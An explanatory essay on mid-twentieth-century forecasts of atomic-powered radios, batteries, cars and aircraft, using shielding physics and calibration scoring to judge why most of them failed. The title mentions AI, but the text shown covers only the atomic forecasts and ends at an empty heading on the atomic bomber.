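# Past Predictions of Technological Transformation: Atomic Everything, Scored Forecasts and What They Suggest About AI

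## What a technology forecast claims and how it is scored

A technology forecast predicts what machines, materials or processes will do, when they will do it and how widely they will be used. The decades after 1945 produced many such predictions about atomic energy. *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* (Woodbury, 1955), a typical example published in the American magazine *Look* in August 1955, predicted that by 2000 atomic energy would be "as commonplace as gasoline". Big power stations would come first. In 10 to 20 years atomic ships would carry passengers across the ocean, and in perhaps 25 years atomic aircraft would fly. Homes and offices would buy atomic heat delivered by pipe. Woodbury doubted only the atomic car, and thought nobody would miss it because petrol would be very cheap once reactors met the heavier demands for energy.

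The forecast date of 2000 came from a trend extrapolation, a forecast made by continuing a measured rate of change. World demand for power was growing by about 25 per cent every ten years, and at that rate it would reach about 2.7 times its 1955 level by 2000. In the forecast, petroleum and cheap coal would run down and uranium would fill the gap. This last step is weak because other substitutes could also replace scarce oil, and the trend gives no reason to expect uranium in particular.

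### Capability, adoption, universality and date

A sentence of the form "everything will run on X by year Y" makes four claims. The capability forecast is that X will be able to do the job, which one working machine would prove. The adoption forecast is that people will use X widely, which also depends on cost, safety, law and demand. The universality forecast is that X will take over most uses in a field or in daily life. The fourth claim is that this will happen by year Y. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it refers to.

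Professional forecasters make similar distinctions. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by an American expert committee, defines a technology forecast as a prediction of a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion. Invention and performance concern capability, while diffusion concerns adoption. A claim that a technology will become universal is a prediction about how far it will eventually spread.

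An invented example shows why capability, adoption and universality should be scored separately. Suppose a magazine in 1960 had forecast that every house would have a dishwasher working by sound waves by 1980. A laboratory builds a good one in 1971. By 1980, some hotels and 2 per cent of households have bought one. The household share reaches 40 per cent by 2000 and rises no further. The capability forecast came true nine years early, the adoption forecast failed at its date but came true later, and the universality forecast failed. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide part of this result, because "wrong" omits the engineers' success and "right but early" omits that most households never bought the machine.

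Real forecasts have also been right in one part and wrong in another. In May 1948, *The Potentialities of Atomic Energy*, an article in the British road-haulage magazine Commercial Motor, reported that some authorities expected fairly large atomic power stations within five to ten years and saw a possibility that atomic energy would replace coal in about 25. Britain and the United States both had stations running by the end of 1957, within the forecast period, but coal remained in use for decades after the 25 years had passed. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 3* reports that nuclear plants still supplied no more than 17 per cent of the world's electricity in 1993.

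But the magazine wrote only of "a possibility", and a possibility that does not come about is not strictly an error. Many old forecasts have this defect. Anyone who scores them has to decide how to count claims hedged with "may" or "some believe", and a generous scorer and a harsh one will get different totals from the same predictions.

### Calibration and overconfidence

The National Research Council's committee thought a forecast should be judged less by its accuracy than by whether decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This test suits an air force choosing what research to fund, but it requires a comparison with events that never happened. Accuracy is easier to check, since anyone can find out whether atomic airliners were flying in 1980.

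A single forecast can be scored as true or false, but judging whether a forecaster's confidence is justified takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90 per cent likely should happen. If twenty forecasts are each made at 90 per cent and only nine come true, the hit rate is 45 per cent, whereas good calibration would have produced about eighteen successes. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the forecasts were independent and each really had a 90 per cent chance, nine or fewer would come true less than once in a million such sets.

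Independence is a strong assumption. Twenty forecasts about atomic cars, trains and aircraft that all assume a lightweight radiation shield will succeed or fail together, so they are closer to one forecast than to twenty.

A common summary measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Zero is perfect. For the twenty forecasts above it comes to

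(9 × 0.1² + 11 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.45.

A person who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better. Confident forecasts score well only when they are right often enough to justify the confidence.

A forecaster is overconfident when their forecasts come true less often than their stated confidence implies. This applies to forecasters who expect too little as well as to those who expect too much too soon, although in everyday use the word suggests only the second group. The eleven failures could be machines that never arrived or machines that the forecaster had ruled out and that arrived anyway. Science News' *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses* (1936) was too pessimistic about atomic energy. Physicists had split the uranium atom within three years, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened twenty-one years after the article.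 The pessimism may have been fair to every method known in 1936, but "hopeless" also covers methods nobody had found yet, and there was no basis for confidence about those.

### Fission, decay and shielding

Whether an atomic forecast was ever plausible depends partly on the physics of reactors. A reactor runs on fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into two lighter ones and releases two or three more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Operators keep this chain reaction steady by absorbing the surplus neutrons, so that on average one neutron from each fission causes another. The fragments heat the fuel, and a coolant carries the heat away, which in a power station is usually used to make steam for a turbine. A reactor has a minimum size because, with too little fuel, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops.

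An atomic battery has no such minimum, because it uses radioactive decay. Unstable nuclei break down by themselves and give off particles, and the battery turns the particles or their heat into electric current. The drawback is that nobody can speed up the decay. Strontium-90, a popular material in the 1950s, takes about 29 years to lose half its nuclei, so it releases its energy slowly over decades, whether or not anyone needs it.

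What excited people was the energy in the fuel. Time's *Atomic Power in Ten Years?* (1940) gave the yield as some 200 million electron-volts per split atom. An electron-volt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting all of them releases

2.56 × 10²⁴ × 2 × 10⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ joules.

A kilogram of petrol yields about 4.5 × 10⁷ joules when it burns. Complete fission of a kilogram of pure uranium-235 yields roughly 1.8 million times as much, which supports Woodbury's claim that uranium has at least a million times the energy of oil. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and if that part alone splits, the ratio falls to about 13,000 to one.

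*Time* also gave a larger number. It divided the energy that fission releases by the energy of the slow neutron that triggers it, a thirtieth of an electron-volt, and got a profit of 6,000,000,000 to 1. The division is correct but has no bearing on what a kilowatt-hour costs. Fuel is the cheap part of nuclear power. The other expenses, for coolant, containment vessels, safety equipment, trained staff and shielding, "build up fast", as *Invention & Technology* wrote.

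Of these, shielding was the biggest obstacle to the small atomic machines. Fission gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and the fragments keep radiating after the reactor shuts down. Neutrons and gamma rays pass through thin metal and injure living tissue. Stopping them takes a thick shield, made of lead or concrete for gamma rays and water or other hydrogen-rich material for neutrons. For fairly energetic gamma rays, each added layer of lead a little over a centimetre thick halves the amount that gets through, so cutting the dose a millionfold takes twenty layers, or about 24 centimetres.

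An engine with half the power needs only one fewer layer of shielding, so making the engine smaller hardly shrinks the shield. A power station or a large ship can accommodate such a shield, but a family car cannot, although Ford presented a model of a reactor-driven car, the Nucleon, in 1958. Shielding was the car's binding constraint, the physical, economic or social limit that stops a technology from serving a particular use.

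Some forecasters knew the obstacles at the time. In 1945 the British magazine Autocar quoted J. T. Thornber, a wartime nuclear researcher, who saw "no technical reason" why an atomic car could not be running within two years. He immediately added that efficient shielding was "an absolute necessity". A reader could take away either the forecast of what was technically possible or the obstacle to it.

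### Two waves of atomic enthusiasm

People hoped to use uranium as a fuel before the atomic bomb existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Excitement about U-235 as coal competitor* describes a search that found ten articles from February 1939 to March 1941, several of them optimistic about atomic power. The search found none from the following three years, when scientists had apparently stopped discussing chain reactions in public.

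The first popular wave began with Hiroshima in August 1945. When President Truman announced the bombing, he said peaceful uses of atomic energy would need long research. By October, according to Boyer (1998) in *Fallout*, he was telling Congress that atomic energy might prove more revolutionary than the wheel, metals or the steam engine. In September, *Our Future Source of Power*, by Northern Engineer (1945) in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, had already predicted that revolutionary changes were close for industry and "all forms of transport".

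Doubts appeared just as quickly, with Science News publishing *Cars Will Run on Gas, Not Atomic Power* (1945) twelve days after Hiroshima. The following February, in *Industrial Uses of Atomic Energy*, Katzin (1946) answered claims about the much-advertised "spoonful" of fuel by pointing to the size of the power plant and the economics of the source. According to the editors who later republished Woodbury's article, hopes for atomic cars and aircraft had died down by the late 1940s, while hopes for atomic medicine and agriculture persisted.

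The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 to control atomic energy, including bombs, tried to keep the public believing in that promise. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, dismissed the silliest claims but told a national radio audience in 1948 to expect one of the most blessed periods in human history. The AEC prepared booklets, films and school materials. In the summer of 1948 it held a month-long exhibition in New York's Central Park with General Electric and Westinghouse, its main contractors for nuclear power. That year 61 per cent of college-educated Americans told the Gallup poll that atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run. Boyer plausibly credits the publicity, but a poll taken after a campaign cannot show what people thought before it.

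The second wave followed President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would allot it to farming, medicine and electricity for "power-starved" regions. He called peaceful atomic power a capability "already proved" and forecast that, if scientists and engineers had enough material, it would rapidly pass into "universal, efficient and economic usage". The only condition he set for going from capability to universal use was the supply of fissionable material. Nobody had yet opened a full-scale commercial nuclear power station, and two years later even Woodbury conceded that atomic electricity could not compete with coal and oil.

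The speech's originality is debatable. The chapter *A Thousand Years into One* traces the idea to Truman's Democrats, who had promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy to soften the political effect of new weapons. Lilienthal's diary supports this. In February 1950, two weeks after Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, Lilienthal wrote that the president agreed "my theme of Atoms for Peace" was what the country needed. The two waves do fit atomic vehicles, but official optimism about atomic energy continued between them.

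Historians also differ on how much substance lay behind the speech. Jacob Darwin Hamblin, in Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* (2021), calls it a propaganda strategy launched without a genuine programme, and describes American officials stalling when Japan and South Korea asked for reactors. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) agrees that the speech was propaganda but notes that within a year Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act, and the United States began to train foreign scientists, release research and sponsor reactors abroad. The two accounts are compatible if American officials made the forecast first and built the programme afterwards.

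### Who spread the forecasts

Peaceful uses of atomic energy gave the White House something hopeful to talk about while the weapons stockpile grew. Companies wanted to enter the field too. Before Eisenhower took office, the president of the chemical company Monsanto had urged a larger private role in nuclear power, according to Distillations. The revised Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to business.

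General Dynamics, which built the first atomic submarine, used the "Atoms for Peace" slogan to shed its reputation as an arms merchant, and later set up a subsidiary to sell research reactors. Walt Disney's television film *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) advertised the Tomorrowland section of the new Disneyland. *New York Times* reporter William Laurence, whom both the newspaper and the government had paid for earlier coverage of the bomb, predicted atomic uses in "a thousand and one fields". Hamblin's article in Nautilus describes all three cases. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* reproduces a 1947 Seagram's whiskey advertisement that also used the promise of the atom.

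A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Woodbury, who had a book about the peaceful atom on sale in 1955, correctly expected Americans to be using atomic electricity within two years. Money and official backing had more effect on which forecasts people heard than on whether the forecasts were right. The sceptics of 1945 and 1946 published magazine articles, while the promoters had travelling exhibitions, school courses and Disney. The atomic predictions that people still remember therefore lean towards the ones somebody paid to spread, and they probably failed more often than the forecasts of the time as a whole.

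## Atomic radios and household batteries

The radio business was among the promoters, and its forecasts about radios are specific enough to check. In October 1945 Hugo Gernsback, editor of the American magazine *Radio-Craft*, told its readers in *Atomic Energy and Radio* (1945) that every radio tube would be its own atomic generator. People would use an atomic "wrist-talkie" to reach friends thousands of miles away through the telephone companies. Households would stop buying electricity, because a silent generator in the living room would turn a few pounds of material into light, heat and air conditioning. He expected the radios in "the not very distant future" and thought the electricity companies would last "a few generations". In April 1944 he had presented a radio tube powered by a speck of radium as an April Fool's joke, but after Hiroshima he called it a distinct possibility.

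Gernsback based the small size of his devices on radioactive decay and their power on fission. He correctly pointed out that radium gives off energy without machinery. But he also assumed that, as in a bomb, nothing would happen until the owner set off a "detonator", so a wristwatch could safely hold thousands of horsepower. Complete fission of a cubic millimetre of uranium-235 would supply a thousand horsepower for about half an hour, but a grain that small is far below the minimum size for a chain reaction, and radium's slow decay cannot be switched on or off.

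David Sarnoff, the head of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radio and television sets and owned the NBC network, predicted similar products. *Science at New Crossroads*, an article in RCA's magazine Radio Age, reports a speech he gave at Boston University on 12 March, almost certainly in 1948. Sarnoff said capsules of nuclear energy might make possible radios no larger than a wristwatch, pocket television sets and pocket radiophones for calling home or the office from anywhere. The forecast could hardly fail, because he gave no date, warned that none of this was just around the corner, and made it depend on world peace and unfettered science.

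### RCA's atomic battery

Six years later, in late January 1954, Sarnoff used an experimental atomic battery to sound a steady tone in his New York office. Radio Age (1954) dates the demonstration to the 27th, and the trade newsletter Television Digest (1954) to the 26th. Paul Rappaport, a 31-year-old RCA physicist, had developed the battery in a research programme that began after the war and had Air Force backing from 1951.

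The fuel was about 1/300 of a cubic centimetre of strontium-90, in a thin layer against a wafer of silicon or germanium. Its activity was 50 millicuries, which means just under two billion strontium nuclei decayed each second. Each one emitted a fast electron, or beta particle, and became yttrium-90, which soon emitted another.

A beta particle that hits the wafer knocks about 200,000 electrons loose. It can free so many because it arrives with hundreds of thousands of electron-volts, and freeing an electron in silicon takes less than four. The freed electrons would normally fall back into place, so RCA alloyed an impurity into the wafer to form a junction, a boundary with a permanent electric field across it. The field sweeps the freed electrons to one side, which builds up a voltage between the two sides and drives a current through a circuit that connects them.

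Television Digest gave the battery's output as a fifth of a volt and 5 microamperes, or 1 microwatt (a millionth of a watt). That was at least a thousand times what earlier radioactive batteries had produced under conditions suitable for a transistor. Most of the freed electrons were still lost. RCA put the bombardment at several billion electrons a second. If three billion electrons each freed 200,000 more and the junction collected them all, the current would be about 100 microamperes, but the battery delivered only 5. RCA's scientists estimated that it used 1 per cent of the decay energy and that the process could never use more than 10 per cent.

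Sarnoff's list of uses began with pocket radios, hearing aids and signal controls. Stronger versions might run portable transmitters and radio beacons for ships and aircraft. He also foresaw atomic batteries powering household appliances, replacing car batteries and perhaps becoming a major source of electricity for all but the heaviest work. E. W. Engstrom, who ran RCA's laboratories, imagined a generator in each home but said this was many years away.

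Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman, both praised the battery. Neither was disinterested, since Strauss had sat on RCA's board and Lilienthal was by then an RCA consultant. Sarnoff and Strauss both compared the battery with Michael Faraday's first electrical machines, whose uses nobody had foreseen either. But Faraday's generator could produce more power if it was built bigger and turned harder, while an atomic battery's output is limited by the fixed rate at which its fuel decays. Raising the battery's efficiency from 1 per cent to the limit of 10 per cent would multiply its output by ten, and any further gain would require more strontium.

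### Dates for the atomic home

Once he had a working cell, Sarnoff began to put dates on his forecasts. In a year-end statement in *Radio Age* (1955), he said that atomic power for the home would be "a reality within the next decade". On a generous reading this came true, because the Shippingport nuclear station in Pennsylvania was supplying the public grid, and therefore homes, by the end of 1957. His next forecast is harder to defend. In a speech on 30 September 1956, reprinted in his collected papers, *Looking Ahead*, he predicted that atomic batteries would be in use within twenty years. They would use cheap waste from reactors, run for many years without recharging and supply both industry and the home, but nobody was running a home on them in 1976.

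Collections of failed predictions usually quote a different line, in which Sarnoff says that atomic batteries will be commonplace long before 1980. He contributed to a *Fortune* magazine book about America in 1980, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Fabulous Future*, and the line probably comes from there. He made much the same forecast in the 1956 speech, with an earlier date, so his score does not depend on this quotation.

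Other forecasters applied the idea to household appliances. Alexander Lewyt, an inventor who manufactured vacuum cleaners, said in 1955 that nuclear-powered ones would probably be a reality in ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 times people predicted the future and got it really wrong* (2019). In 1964 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted that the appliances of 2014 would have no cords. Like Sarnoff, he reasoned that the isotopes would be cheap because fission power stations would produce them as a by-product, according to the reprint in Scientific American's *What the world of 2014 looks like, according to Isaac Asimov*.

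### A microwatt against a pocket radio

The first transistor pocket radio, the Regency TR-1, went on sale on 18 October 1954, less than nine months after RCA's demonstration. It cost $49.95, according to *Regency TR-1*, a website about the radio. It ran on a 22.5-volt chemical battery and drew about 4 milliamperes, so it needed

22.5 × 0.004 = 0.09 watts,

or 90 milliwatts. That is 90,000 times the output of RCA's cell. Sarnoff had estimated that ten cells could already power a small portable radio, which for the TR-1 is too few by a factor of 9,000. Ten microwatts might have been enough for an earphone and a strong local station, but not for the loudspeaker set that customers could buy that autumn.

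Television Digest reported that the strontium in one cell cost $25 to refine and that mass production might cut this to 10 cents. These figures are enough to work out what an atomic TR-1 would have required.

| Strontium-90 for one TR-1 | At 1 per cent efficiency | At the 10 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| RCA cells | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Activity | 4,500 curies | 450 curies |
| Cost at $25 a cell | $2.25 million | $225,000 |
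| Cost at 10 cents a cell | $9,000 | $900 |
| Heat, day and night | about 30 watts | about 3 watts |

Even with the best possible efficiency and the price RCA hoped for, a $50 radio would have held $900 worth of fuel, not counting the cost of the wafers. At the efficiency RCA had reached, the strontium would have filled about 300 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of the TR-1's case.

Long life does not make up for such low power. If its crystal survived, one RCA cell would deliver about 1,300 joules over the decades until its strontium had decayed, whereas the TR-1's battery delivered about 6,500 joules in twenty hours.

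The danger also grows with the quantity of strontium. The body stores strontium in bone, much as it does calcium. Anyone who swallowed the contents of a single cell would take in more than a thousand times the amount that gives a radiation worker a full year's permitted dose. RCA expected purified strontium to need little shielding, because beta particles barely penetrate metal. That is reasonable for the tiny quantity in one cell, but beta particles give off X-rays as they slow down, and the X-rays from thousands of curies require a heavy lead shield.

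The forecast of household power had a deeper problem, which no improvement in the battery could solve. About 6 per cent of uranium-235 fissions produce a nucleus of strontium-90. That nucleus and its yttrium later release about 1.13 million electron-volts in beta particles, so each fission leaves behind, on average,

0.058 × 1.13 million ≈ 65,000 electron-volts

for a battery to use. The fission itself has already released 200 million, about 3,000 times as much. Caesium-137, the other abundant long-lived product, adds only a similar amount. A country with enough reactor waste to run its homes on atomic batteries would therefore have had more than a thousand times as much energy from the reactors already, and would hardly need the batteries. The problem of scale was public early on. Within two months of Sarnoff's demonstration Science News ran an article under the headline *1,000 Cubic Feet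 for Atomic Car Battery* (1954).

### What powered the pocket radio

Pocket radios arrived because the transistor cut the power a radio needed. Radio & Television News' *A New Pocket Radio* (1955) explained that the TR-1 used only a fraction of the power of a comparable vacuum-tube set, so its designers could leave out one battery and make the remaining one both smaller and longer-lasting. Chemical batteries were also improving, and mercury cells and rechargeable nickel-cadmium batteries were on the market by 1959. Harris's *Recent Developments in Battery Design* (1959) still listed atomic batteries among the promising types for the future.

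Sarnoff and Gernsback correctly predicted portable communication devices but were wrong about how they would be powered. Sarnoff had recommended portable radio for the individual in August 1922, and people later carried radios, telephones and television screens in their pockets. A smartwatch does what Gernsback wanted from the wrist-talkie. Both men assumed that such small devices would need a revolutionary source of power, but the electronics came to need so little power that an ordinary battery was enough. Sarnoff had the information to see this. Time reported him telling radio engineers that within seven years transistors would take electronics into fields that tubes could not serve.

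Rappaport's junction did better with light as its source of energy. Physics Today's *Betavoltaic power sources* traces both modern solar cells and betavoltaics (batteries of RCA's type) to his work in 1953. This is generous to RCA, since Bell Laboratories announced the first practical silicon solar cell in April 1954, but the two devices are closely related. In a solar cell, light knocks the electrons loose. Full sunshine delivers about 100 milliwatts per square centimetre and needs no refining or shielding.

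### Watches, hearts and spacecraft

Atomic batteries also often failed before their fuel ran out. Beta particles gradually damage the crystal, as RCA acknowledged in 1954, and Time later reported that most atomic batteries had produced too little electricity or stopped working too soon. One remedy was promethium-147, whose slower beta particles do less damage. Walter Kidde Nuclear Laboratories used it in a battery for the Elgin watch company, and Radio & TV News' *Miniature Atomic-Powered Battery* (1957) described a cell that would run a watch for five years. A watch needs so little power that the battery's low output was enough. But promethium loses half its radioactivity every 2.6 years, and the atomic watch never became common.

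A heart pacemaker needs little power too, and a long-lived battery matters far more in one because replacing it means surgery. By the mid-1970s surgeons could choose the Betacel, a promethium battery that *Radioisotope Battery Using Schottky Barrier Devices* (Manasse and Tse, 1976) mentions as commercially available. A second kind, about the size of an AA cell, made electricity from a radioactive isotope's heat. Patients in France, Russia and the United States carried these, according to Atomic Insights, a website that campaigns for nuclear energy. Lithium batteries, which lasted for years without radioactive material, then took over the market.

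The heat-driven battery, or radioisotope thermoelectric generator (RTG), had its greatest success in space. It contains pairs of materials that produce a voltage when one end is hot and the other cold, so the beta or alpha particles don't have to pass through a delicate crystal. In January 1959 President Eisenhower displayed an RTG called the SNAP-3 on his desk for the press. It was billed as the world's first atomic battery, although RCA's had appeared five years earlier. Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space* (2026) recounts that an AEC officer, Colonel Jack Armstrong, had told Congress about the programme a year before the display and said that Sputnik's long-lasting signals had helped to spur it, although Sputnik in fact ran on chemical batteries.

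The US Navy launched the first satellite with a radioisotope thermoelectric generator (RTG) on 29 June 1961. Most satellites near Earth use solar cells, but sunlight in the outer solar system is too weak for many missions. RTGs powered the two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, for more than 45 years.

One item on Sarnoff's 1954 list did come true in this form when the Soviet Union put hundreds of strontium-90 RTGs into lighthouses and radio beacons on remote coasts. In 2001, three men in a Georgian forest found two abandoned strontium sources from Soviet generators and used them to keep warm. All three suffered severe radiation injuries, and one later died. Each source held several times as much strontium as an atomic TR-1 would have needed.

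### Atomic batteries since 2024

The idea of an atomic battery for consumers returned in January 2024, when the Beijing company Betavolt announced the BV100, a coin-sized battery fuelled by nickel-63. Betavolt gave its output as 100 microwatts and its life as 50 years. The claimed output is a hundred times that of RCA's cell, but a TR-1 would still need 900 BV100s, with a combined volume of about a litre. The company also talked of phones that would never need charging and planned a one-watt version for 2025. A gram of pure nickel-63 releases about 5.8 milliwatts, so one watt requires more than 170 grams even if the battery converts all the released energy into electricity, and about 1.7 kilograms at 10 per cent efficiency.

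Atomic batteries are better suited to devices that need very little power. In December 2024 the University of Bristol and the UK Atomic Energy Authority announced a battery that holds carbon-14 inside artificial diamond, with medical implants among its intended uses. It produces microwatts of power. The American company City Labs makes batteries with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Its own review, *Betavoltaic Batteries*, points out that tritium is already in public use in exit signs, watches and gun sights, and so faces lighter regulation than promethium-147 or nickel-63. Hard-to-reach sensors are a natural market, since betavoltaics also work in heat and cold that stop chemical batteries.

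Some advocates think that rules and supply have held back larger nuclear batteries. Atomic Insights' *Earth Bound RTG Systems* argues that government bodies are the only suppliers of suitable isotopes, that better manufacturing could cut costs by several orders of magnitude, and that regulators should treat RTGs as simple, reliable devices. Cheaper isotopes and easier licences might well decide whether an Arctic weather station uses an RTG, but a house would still need a very large source. RTGs turn only about 5 per cent of their heat into electricity, so a home that used 300 watts on average would need about 900,000 curies of strontium, which would give off 6,000 watts of heat in summer as well as winter.

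## Atomic cars and aircraft

A car on the road needs more than ten times as much power as an average home, so forecasts of atomic vehicles relied on fission reactors instead of batteries. A reactor could easily supply the power, but it needed a heavy shield to protect the people on board. The weight of that shield ruled out atomic cars and helped keep an American atomic aircraft from flying, despite fifteen years and about $1 billion of work.

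Hopes for the car came first. On 29 November 1945 a crowd gathered in Westminster to watch what John Wilson, an inventor from Harrow, called the first atomic car. The minister of fuel and power attended, along with newsreel vans and more than 40 motoring correspondents and science writers, according to Papers Past's *First Atomic Car?*, a cable report from the New Zealand press. Alleged sabotage postponed the trial. At about the same time, J. T. Thornber told Autocar that an atomic car could be running within two years. He also reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb, expected the Americans to have an atomic railway locomotive in two years. Thornber admitted that nobody could yet be certain whether to risk such lethal material in anything as vulnerable as a car, but he trusted human genius to find the necessary protection.

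### The weight of a shield

About 1.5 centimetres of lead halves the dose from a reactor's most penetrating gamma rays, so *x* centimetres cut it to 2^(−*x*/1.5) of its original value.

Water slows neutrons better than lead does. A neutron loses half its energy on average when it hits one of the hydrogen nuclei in water, which has about the same mass, but it keeps nearly all its speed when it bounces off a heavy lead nucleus. Boron can then absorb the slowed neutrons. *Atoms in the Air* (1946), an editorial in the American aviation magazine Air Trails, said that a handful of household borax would stop neutrons much better than lead.

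The editor estimated that the shield for an atomic engine would weigh about 100 tons, with walls of lead two feet thick or of aluminium ten feet thick. He thought both would weigh the same because stopping the rays depends mainly on how much matter is in their way. The weights would be roughly equal for a flat wall, but not for a shell around a reactor, because a thicker shell has a much larger outer surface. Around a reactor one metre across, two feet of lead would weigh about 59 tonnes and ten feet of aluminium about 500.

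A rough calculation shows why the shield would make an atomic car heavy. A 100-horsepower engine needs a reactor that produces about 400 kilowatts of heat. Without a shield, the reactor's gamma rays would give anyone two metres away a fatal dose in well under a minute. To bring the dose down to a level fit for radiation workers, the shield must cut it about a hundred millionfold, which means halving it 27 times.

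Suppose the reactor, with its coolant and casing, is a ball one metre across. A metre of water for the neutrons, which is on the thin side, also supplies about six of the gamma-ray halvings. Lead has to supply the other 21. That takes about 32 centimetres, or 35 with an allowance for rays that scatter their way through. With the lead inside and the water outside, the two layers weigh

4/3 × π × (0.85³ − 0.50³) × 11.3 ≈ 23 tonnes of lead,

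4/3 × π × (1.85³ − 0.85³) × 1.0 ≈ 24 tonnes of water.

The total is 47 tonnes (about 52 American tons), excluding the reactor, the engine and the car. The finished ball is 3.7 metres across, as wide as an American motorway lane.

This agrees with the usual estimate. Smithsonian magazine's *Visions of Nuclear-Powered Cars Captivated Cold War America* reports that scientists expected a shielded car to weigh at least 50 tons, more than 25 times the weight of an average vehicle. The agreement may be partly luck, since the website Curious Droid traces a figure of 50 tonnes to a 1937 analysis of a radium-powered car, before anyone knew about fission.

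Cutting the engine's power to a tenth would save only a few centimetres of lead and about 20 centimetres of water, and the shield would still weigh about 35 tonnes. Designers could save more weight by shielding only the side that faced the seats, but that would expose pedestrians and other motorists to radiation.

### The Nucleon and the Astral

Car makers and magazines liked the idea anyway. Vance's *Ford went extra mile with atomic cars* recalls that *Motor Trend* put "Tomorrow's Atom Car!" on its cover in April 1951. In February 1958 Ford unveiled the most famous atomic car, the Nucleon. It was a three-eighths-scale plastic model that weighs 45 pounds, according to *Ford Nucleon Scale Model, 1958*, a page from The Henry Ford, the museum that owns it. In the design, a "power capsule" with a radioactive core hung between two booms at the back. Ford's stylists imagined that such a car might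 travel 5,000 miles or more before it needed a charging station, and that these stations would largely replace petrol stations.

Ford was cautious about the prospects for atomic cars. AllCarIndex's *1958 Ford Nucleon* reproduces the company's description, in which George Walker, the head of styling, says that atomic cars are "not practical at the moment". According to the description, new developments in metallurgy and other sciences could conceivably bring them sooner than expected. The stylists had assumed that reactors and their shielding would some day become smaller and lighter, and Walker thought it "reasonable to suppose" that engineers would eventually find a way, but he gave no date. The Henry Ford's *Nucleon, a Glimpse into an Atomic-Powered Future* calls the car "more a public relations exercise than serious research and development".

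Walker still made an undated, heavily hedged forecast about capability, but the physics made it unlikely to come true. Engineers can shrink a reactor, but the thickness of the shield depends on the radiation. Even if the reactor in the calculation above shrank to a point, the same layers of lead and water would weigh about 12 tonnes. Denser metals would not help much either. Tungsten is 1.7 times as dense as lead, but using it instead would only reduce the 47 tonnes to about 38.

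Later writers described this styling exercise as an engineering programme. Damn Interesting's *The Atomic Automobile* (2006) calls the Nucleon the most ambitious project in Ford's history, describes its steam turbines and cooling loop, and says that Ford scrapped it when lighter shielding failed to appear. Ford's description mentions no turbines, and there was no engineering project to scrap. The science series NOVA says Ford was "counting on" tiny reactors. The Truth About Cars' *That Time When Ford Tried to Shove a Nuclear Reactor* claims that Ford believed small reactors would be as common as carburettors by the 1980s. Someone scoring old predictions from that article would mark Ford wrong on a confident, dated forecast that it never issued. Motor1's *Ford Envisioned A Nuclear-Powered Car In The '50s With A 5,000-Mile Range* (2023), whose writer had the original press release, accurately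 describes the car as a design study.

The Studebaker-Packard Astral appeared in South Bend, Indiana, in January 1958. According to Curbside Classic's *Curbside Concept*, the city's art centre had asked Studebaker for a vehicle that would meet the needs of commuters in 25 years. The stylists produced a full-size mock-up without a motor. The vehicle was meant to balance on one wheel using a gyroscope, hover over land and water, and prevent collisions with a force field. A design that included a force field was not a serious forecast for 1983, but the Astral also had an electronic map on its console, a feature many commuters now have.

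Ford returned to the idea of a nuclear car in 1962 with the Seattle-ite XXI, another three-eighths-scale model, for the Seattle World's Fair. By then Ford was also hedging on the power source, and its brochure proposed either fuel cells or "a compact nuclear device".

### Warnings before 1950

Several people foresaw the failure of the atomic car more than ten years before the Nucleon. Science News and Leonard Katzin had both raised doubts by February 1946. Katzin considered cars, trains and ships together and treated the size of the power plant as the first consideration. He was right to do so, because size determined which vehicles could carry a reactor.

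By November the editor of Air Trails was reporting that atomic scientists had made it "abundantly clear" over the past year that atomic engines would suit steamships and possibly large locomotives, but not cars or ordinary aircraft. An ocean liner could easily carry a 100-ton shield, he wrote, but "100-ton automobiles are too hard to find parking places for".

Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, gave the same verdict on cars in a speech in New York in February 1947. The driver would sit too close to the reactor to be protected from its radiation, according to Chronicle (Levin)'s *Not for Motor Cars* (1947), a New Zealand newspaper report. In 1948 Commercial Motor warned that a reactor with its steel and concrete might weigh thousands of tons. It expected road vehicles to use atomic power as electricity from power stations, and saw "a remarkable future for the battery-electric vehicle".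 Nuclear stations now supply about a fifth of American electricity, so many electric cars run partly on atomic power.

Sceptics who turned out to be right are easy to find in hindsight, but those who called atomic energy hopeless in 1936 were wrong. Fermi's objection to the atomic car, unlike theirs, rested on how radiation passes through matter, which physicists already understood and engineers could not change.

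Aircraft were a harder case, and experts disagreed about them. Fermi thought atomic power could probably drive them. *Popular Science*'s *Mobile Atomic Engines* (1949) reported that engineers expected a shielded engine for naval vessels fairly soon, and that one light enough for "huge aircraft" might be possible later. The editor of *Air Trails* calculated that an aircraft able to carry a 100-ton engine would weigh at least 700 to 800 tons, nearly four times the weight of a fully loaded B-36, the largest bomber of the period. He guessed that the Army's new contractor was really planning a small, uncrewed aircraft.

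### The atomic bomber

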